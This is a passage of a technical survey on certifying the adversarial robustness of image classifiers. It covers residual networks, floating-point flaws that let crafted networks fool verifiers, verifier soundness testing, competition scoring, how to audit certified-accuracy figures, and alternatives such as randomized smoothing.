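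For residual networks, the evidence is older or less complete. In 2020, Xu and colleagues' WideResNet reached 15.86 per cent certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. The tuned CNN7 now reaches 30.67 per cent at the same radius. This improvement came from better training of a smaller network, and nobody has published similar tuning for a residual network.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, trained a ResNet-18 with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 35.94 per cent. They report a "robust" accuracy of 25.82 per cent, which is probably certified accuracy, since accuracy under their attack was higher, at about 30.6 per cent. The clean and "robust" accuracies are a little higher than those of Mirman and colleagues' ResNet-18 (32.3 and 22.3 per cent), but lower than the clean and certified accuracies of the tuned CNN7 with CROWN-IBP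 (52.47 and 34.41 per cent).

That gap is not a fair measure of how much skip connections reduce accuracy. Jung and Szyller needed the network only as a baseline for a study of weak spots in robust models. They used the certified loss at full weight throughout training, without the gradual transition from clean loss that Kaulen and colleagues found important, and they did not search for the best settings.

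The results at 2/255 are less clear. De Palma trained a PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18 that applies batch normalization and ReLU before each convolution, with and without a teacher. His branch-and-bound verifier did not support this network, so he certified it with CROWN alone. The fair comparison is with CNN7 networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained with previously published settings and also certified with CROWN alone.

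| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | CC-IBP | 73.40% | 52.88% |
| PreActResNet18 | CC-Dist | 74.01% | 53.63% |
| CNN7 | IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% |
| CNN7 | SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% |
| CNN7 | MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% |

The residual network with CC-Dist has a slightly higher certified accuracy than any CNN7 in the table, and its clean accuracy is between IBP's and those of the two newer methods. It offers a different trade-off and isn't clearly worse. Branch and bound raises the certified accuracy of SABR and MTL-IBP networks by more than ten points, but it is unknown whether it would help the residual network as much.

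A residual teacher did not help a plain student either. On Tiny ImageNet, the PreActResNet18 teacher had a clean accuracy of 50.90 per cent, compared with 47.18 per cent for the CNN7 teacher, but its student was about one point worse than the CNN7 teacher's student in both clean and certified accuracy. The residual teacher was trained for only 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100, so longer training might change this result.

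In theory, skip connections and added depth could both help and harm certified accuracy. Box certificates need more than one hidden layer, and skip connections give a deep network short paths that are easier to train. But box analysis adds the radii of the two paths in every block, and it can miss more cancellations with each added layer. In the available results, neither skip connections nor depth beyond seven layers has clearly improved certified accuracy. It remains unknown whether they reduce it, because no study has trained the same network with and without skip connections, using a current loss and equal tuning for both.

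## Checking a certificate and a reported result

A verifier's answer of "proved" can be misleading because the proof may apply to an idealized network instead of the program that runs, or may result from a bug in the verifier. A published percentage may also measure something other than certified accuracy.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The soundness proofs for abstract transformers assume exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every operation. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 but not 2²⁴ + 1, which it rounds back to 2²⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

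(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

The 64-bit format gives 1 both times. So a sum can depend on the number format and on the order of addition. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels adds 576 products for each output, and the order in which it adds them depends on the software library, the processor and sometimes the timing of parallel threads.

Suppose a margin is (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) − 0.5. Its exact value is 0.5, so a proof in real arithmetic that the margin is positive is correct. But a program that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point returns −0.5 and picks the wrong class. Rounding can also make a verifier accept a false property. If the exact margin is 0.5 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) = −0.5, a verifier that adds in the same way computes +0.5.

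Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers. Rounding usually changes their scores only slightly, which matters when a margin is close to zero.

### Networks and images that fool a verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these small errors to find adversarial examples that a verifier had ruled out. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the network into a mixed-integer program and solves it with the commercial solver Gurobi. Their method has three steps:

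1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just proves robustness.
2. Use the verifier to find a point in the ball where the margin is almost zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of this point, without leaving the ball, and keep those that lower the margin computed by the running network.

One test used 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, running each image with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, the running network misclassified an image even though the verifier had ruled this out. The Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

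This failure rate does not apply to ordinary test images, because Jia and Rinard adjusted each image to have almost no margin. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images. It proved robustness for none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds happened to leave room for error.

An attacker who can also design the network can make CROWN certify a classification that the running network does not always produce. Jia and Rinard built a small network with two scores. One is the constant 10⁻⁷. The other, u, comes from a ReLU whose input has an exact maximum of 0 on the ball, so in exact arithmetic u is always 0 and the constant score is higher. CROWN merges the always-active layers before this ReLU into one affine map and confirms that the constant score is higher. The running network computes the same layers one at a time, with different rounding errors, and at some inputs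 u exceeds 10⁻⁷. Jia and Rinard found such inputs for all five implementations.

Rejecting certificates with small margins would not stop this attack. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ turns the exact margin into 1, and the attacker can spread the factor over several layers so that no single weight looks suspicious.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the mixed-integer solver to build networks with a hidden backdoor that the complete verifier missed. Very small changes to the weights defeated this particular attack.

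Verifiers based on sound bound propagation do not have this weakness, but they can still be wrong about the network's outputs on a real machine. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns its outputs on a particular system. If the order of addition varies between runs, one input can have several possible outputs, and a practically sound verifier must cover all of them.

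A neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so its output shows which number format is in use. Szász and colleagues used differences in precision and in the order of operations to build networks that behave normally in theory but change their classifications on a chosen system. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The danger is mainly from networks from untrusted sources, since an honest designer has no reason to include such a neuron.

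### Bounds that cover rounding errors

The standard remedy for rounding error is to store each coefficient as an interval. After every operation, the verifier rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. It also contains the result the network computes when it runs, if the verifier and the network use the same number format and add in the same order.

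Outward rounding alone does not account for a network that adds the same numbers in a different order from the verifier. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a verifier that computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 makes no rounding error and obtains the interval [1, 1]. A network that computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ rounds the first sum to 2²⁴ and returns 0.

GPUPoly therefore allows for different orders of summation. According to Müller and colleagues, it moves each term of every sum to the next representable number in the direction that widens the bounds. In the example, 2²⁴ becomes the interval from 2²⁴ − 1 to 2²⁴ + 2, and −2²⁴ becomes the interval from −2²⁴ − 2 to −2²⁴ + 1. The sum then lies between about −2 and 4, which includes both 0 and 1.

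The GPUPoly paper states that its bounds cover all rounding modes and orders. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary, despite such claims. One step per term may be too small an allowance for a long sum. If ten separate ones replace the 1 in the example and the verifier adds them first, the same allowance gives an interval from about 6 to 15. A network that starts with 2²⁴ loses each one to rounding and returns 0, which is outside that interval. A general guarantee needs an allowance that grows with the number of terms.

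Interval coefficients double GPUPoly's memory use, more than double its floating-point operations, and rule out standard matrix multiplication libraries. Many verifiers avoid this overhead by leaving rounding errors out of their bounds, as the CROWN-IBP program in the GPUPoly experiments did. PyRAT's developers describe it as floating-point sound on ordinary processors, but in the 2026 competition it ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

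Proving robustness on a slightly larger ball leaves some margin for rounding errors, but it does not replace a bound on them. Jia and Rinard also considered exact rational arithmetic, which would remove rounding errors from the verifier. However, the proof would still apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which standard deep learning libraries do not provide.

### Quantized networks

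Quantization stores weights and neuron values as integers with few bits, usually to save memory and time. It can also make a network's results independent of the order of addition. Jia and Rinard give a simple condition for this. Suppose all neuron values are multiples of s₀, all weights are multiples of s₁, and a computed sum is never off by more than E. The exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple always recovers the exact one, so all systems that keep the error within E return the same result.

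The verifier must then handle rounding as part of the network. In November 2026, Debbas and colleagues published a zonotope rule for a quantized ReLU layer, which rounds each input x to an integer and limits it to the range from 0 to C:

y = clamp(round(x), 0, C).

Treating rounding and clamping separately would add two noise symbols per neuron. Their rule encloses the combined staircase between two parallel lines and adds only one. If the input range [l, u] crosses 0 but stays well below C, and r is the largest rounded output, the slope and height of the band are

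λ = r/(r − l − ½) and height = λ(½ − l).

For inputs between −2 and 2, the slope is 0.57 and the height is 1.43, compared with 0.5 and 1 for an ordinary ReLU. With steps a hundred times finer, the same range runs from −200 to 200, and the height is 100.4 steps, only slightly more than the ordinary ReLU's 100. So rounding loosens the bounds noticeably only when a neuron's range spans few steps.

Debbas and colleagues used this rule to bound the difference between the original and the quantized network. This bound does not prove robustness by itself, but it can be combined with a robustness proof for the original network. If the original network's margin is at least m on the ball and quantization changes no score by more than δ, the quantized network's margin is at least m − 2δ.

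On the ACAS Xu networks, constrained zonotopes gave bounds 70 to 85 per cent narrower than those from the symbolic method of QEBVerif, an earlier tool, at the two smallest radii, but QEBVerif's bounds were tighter at larger radii. Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times faster on average. The experiments covered small feed-forward networks, so they do not show how well the rule works on a quantized ResNet.

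### Testing a verifier with hidden counterexamples

A verifier based on a correct theory can still have errors in its code. Testing it on false properties can reveal them. But verifiers usually start with an attack, and if the attack finds a counterexample, the test never reaches the code that computes proofs.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to have counterexamples that attacks cannot easily find. They chose a random point near the edge of a ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also trained against attacks on the rest of the ball, using the 300 most recent attack results for each input so that the network would stay robust to earlier attacks. They then discarded every counterexample found by AutoAttack or by a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The final benchmark had 26 small networks and 206 hidden counterexamples.

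The tests exposed false proofs by three well-known verifiers. On one network with average pooling, α,β-CROWN reported all nine false properties as proved when it split on ReLUs, and six when it split on inputs. NeuralSAT made the same kind of error. Zhou and colleagues traced both failures to auto_LiRPA, whose code was written for neighbouring pooling windows that never overlap or leave gaps. For other networks, it returned wrong bounds without warning. Average pooling is affine, so its exact rule is among the simplest in the analysis, and the error was only in the code. The developers have since fixed it.

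The 2023 version of Marabou claimed to prove all ten false properties on a tanh network and 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an external solver but did not identify the exact cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims in these tests, though neither supported the transformers. Passing the benchmark is useful evidence that a verifier is sound, but not proof, since a bug may affect only layers or network sizes that the benchmark does not contain.

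### How the competition treats wrong answers

VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong result, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has a more than 93.75 per cent chance of being right. However, the organizers usually don't know the true answer. They can penalize a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and otherwise the false proof earns points.

In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. These results later turned out to be unsound. Benchmarks with known answers help catch such errors. One of them, SAT ReLU, translates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas into networks, using the same basic idea as the NP-hardness proof.

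Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT in 2026, 58 for nnenum and one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples.

The rules for counterexamples also changed in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of the input and output conditions, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" just outside the ball. Now the input must lie exactly in the ball, and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime computes the output. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

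### Machine-checked rules and proofs

Tests can find errors but cannot rule them out. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which automatically proves that abstract transformers are sound. The user writes a rule in ConstraintFlow, and ProveSound builds a small symbolic network of the neurons that the rule can involve, with variables for their values, weights and bounds. An SMT solver then searches for values of these variables for which the old bounds hold and the new ones fail. If no such values exist, the rule is sound for every network it covers, whatever the depth.

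Suppose someone omits the constant term from DeepPoly's upper line for a ReLU and writes y ≤ ux/(u − l). With l = −2, u = 2 and x = 2, the line gives 1, but the ReLU returns 2. A solver can find such a counterexample without analysing any particular network.

ProveSound checks the mathematical rule, so it would not find the pooling error in auto_LiRPA's code. Singh and colleagues explain that large libraries are hard to verify directly because they mix the mathematics with complicated code. Neuton narrows the gap between rule and code by proving that compilation preserves a rule's meaning, but the proof does not cover the basic array operations or floating-point arithmetic.

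A proof-producing verifier returns evidence for each result. In Example A against the score 2.5, the evidence could be the three cases from branch and bound, with a linear inequality for each. A separate checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole ball and that each inequality gives a positive margin. It would not need to repeat the search for good splits, slopes or multipliers, so it could be much simpler than the verifier, and it could use exact arithmetic.

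A checkable proof of robustness protects against bugs in the verifier's search, but it is still about the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues note that existing tools for producing proofs are tied to particular verifiers. VNN-COMP does not yet require checkable proofs of robustness, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

### What a reported percentage depends on

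A radius is meaningful only with its pixel scale, since 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 1 equals 8 on pixels from 0 to 255. If the normalization is outside the verified network, the radius applies to normalized values, and the ball around the original CIFAR-10 image is only about a fifth as wide as the reported radius suggests. If the ball is clipped to the valid pixel range, the certificate covers only valid images.

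A benchmark that removes easy images gives a solved rate, not a certified accuracy. Even if no images are removed, a small sample leaves statistical uncertainty. If 229 of 1,000 randomly chosen images have proofs, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points.

The way undecided images are counted can change which network looks better. In the 2026 competition report, a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent, with 6.58 per cent of the properties timing out. A wider version has a certified accuracy of 60.28 per cent and a timeout rate of 14.33 per cent. If every property that timed out were true, the wider network would have the higher figure, 74.61 per cent against 72.62. Its lower certified accuracy therefore does not show that it is less robust.

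### An audit of the ResNet-34 result

GPUPoly's result for ResNet-34 contains three numbers: 1,000 test images, 356 correct classifications and 229 proofs. The audit goes as follows.

1. The property is robustness on a maximum-norm ball of radius 8/255.
2. The images are the first 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, not a selection of easy or hard cases.
3. The network misclassifies 644 of them. These count as failures even if the network gives the same wrong class throughout the ball.
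4. GPUPoly proves robustness for 229 of the 356 correctly classified images and leaves 127 undecided.
5. The certified accuracy is 229/1,000 = 22.9 per cent. The true share of images that are correctly classified and robust lies between 22.9 and 35.6 per cent.

Dividing the number of certified images by the 356 that the network classifies correctly gives 64 per cent. This shows how often the verifier succeeds when the network is right, but it is a poor measure of how useful the network is. A network that classifies only ten images correctly would score 100 per cent if GPUPoly certified all ten.

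The denominator also changes the comparison with other networks from the same experiment.

| Network | Correct | Proved | Proved, as a share of correct images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet-18 | 321 | 260 | 81.0% | 26.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 372 | 268 | 72.0% | 26.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 356 | 229 | 64.3% | 22.9% |

SkipNet-18 is nine points ahead of ResNet-18 by the share of correct images but 0.8 points behind in certified accuracy, a difference too small to rank the two networks reliably.

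Mirman and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 19.5 per cent for their ResNet-34 at the same radius. They used all 10,000 test images and a less precise analysis, so GPUPoly's higher figure does not mean the network became more robust.

### What lies outside the ball

A maximum-norm certificate covers any combination of pixel changes up to the radius, including patterns that no camera would produce, but it does not cover many ordinary changes. Brightening every pixel by 9/255 moves the image outside a ball of radius 8/255. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can change pixel values along a sharp edge by almost their full range. Rotation, blur and partial occlusion need their own input regions and proofs.

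Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often similar new images would receive a correct and provably robust classification, but it does not certify any of them. A user can run the verifier on a new photograph, usually without knowing the photograph's correct class. If the verifier succeeds, it proves that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, but not that the answer is correct.

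### Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

Two other approaches give robustness guarantees on ImageNet, the standard collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes. Both usually limit the Euclidean norm of the change to an image, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If this class has a probability of at least p > ½ under noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed classification cannot change within the radius

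R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The method can use any network because it needs only the network's answers. But p has to be estimated from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the smoothed classifier instead of the original network.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.1 per cent. Their smoothed ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 49 per cent on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues reached 71 per cent at the same radius by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

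Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast their outputs can change. If the margin at an image is m and changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs, it stays positive within a radius of m/K. For a residual block, a simple bound on the rate of change is 1 plus the bound for its branch. This bound ignores cancellation, as boxes do. In 2023, Hu and colleagues avoided this loss of precision by using a linear branch G and placing the activation after the addition, so that they could bound the single matrix I + G. Their network had a certified accuracy of 35 per cent on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.14.

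| | Abstract interpretation | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded residual networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | Maximum | Euclidean | Euclidean |
| Certainty | Deterministic | Small failure probability per image | Deterministic |
| Cost per image | About 2 runs with boxes, far more with DeepPoly | Typically 100,000 runs | About 1 run, once the network's bounds are known |
| ImageNet certified accuracy | None reported for Scepter's VGG-16 | 71% at radius 0.5 (2023) | 35% at radius 36/255 (2023) |

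The 2023 figures may not be the current records, and they can't be compared directly because they use different radii and very different norms. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. A certificate for a Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only 0.5/388 = 0.0013, a third of one step in an 8-bit image. But it also covers changing a single value by half its full range, which a certificate for a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 does not.

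### A checklist

- Compare the verified network with the one in use, including its weights, normalization, number format and software.
- Find out whether the bounds cover rounding errors and different orders of addition.
- Look for tests with known counterexamples, machine-checked rules or proofs that a separate program can check.
- Write down the norm, radius and pixel scale, and check whether the analysis clips the ball.
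- Find out how the images were chosen, and divide the number of proofs by all of them, including those that the network misclassified.
- Report timeouts and other undecided images separately from counterexamples.
- List the changes that matter in the intended use but lie outside the ball.
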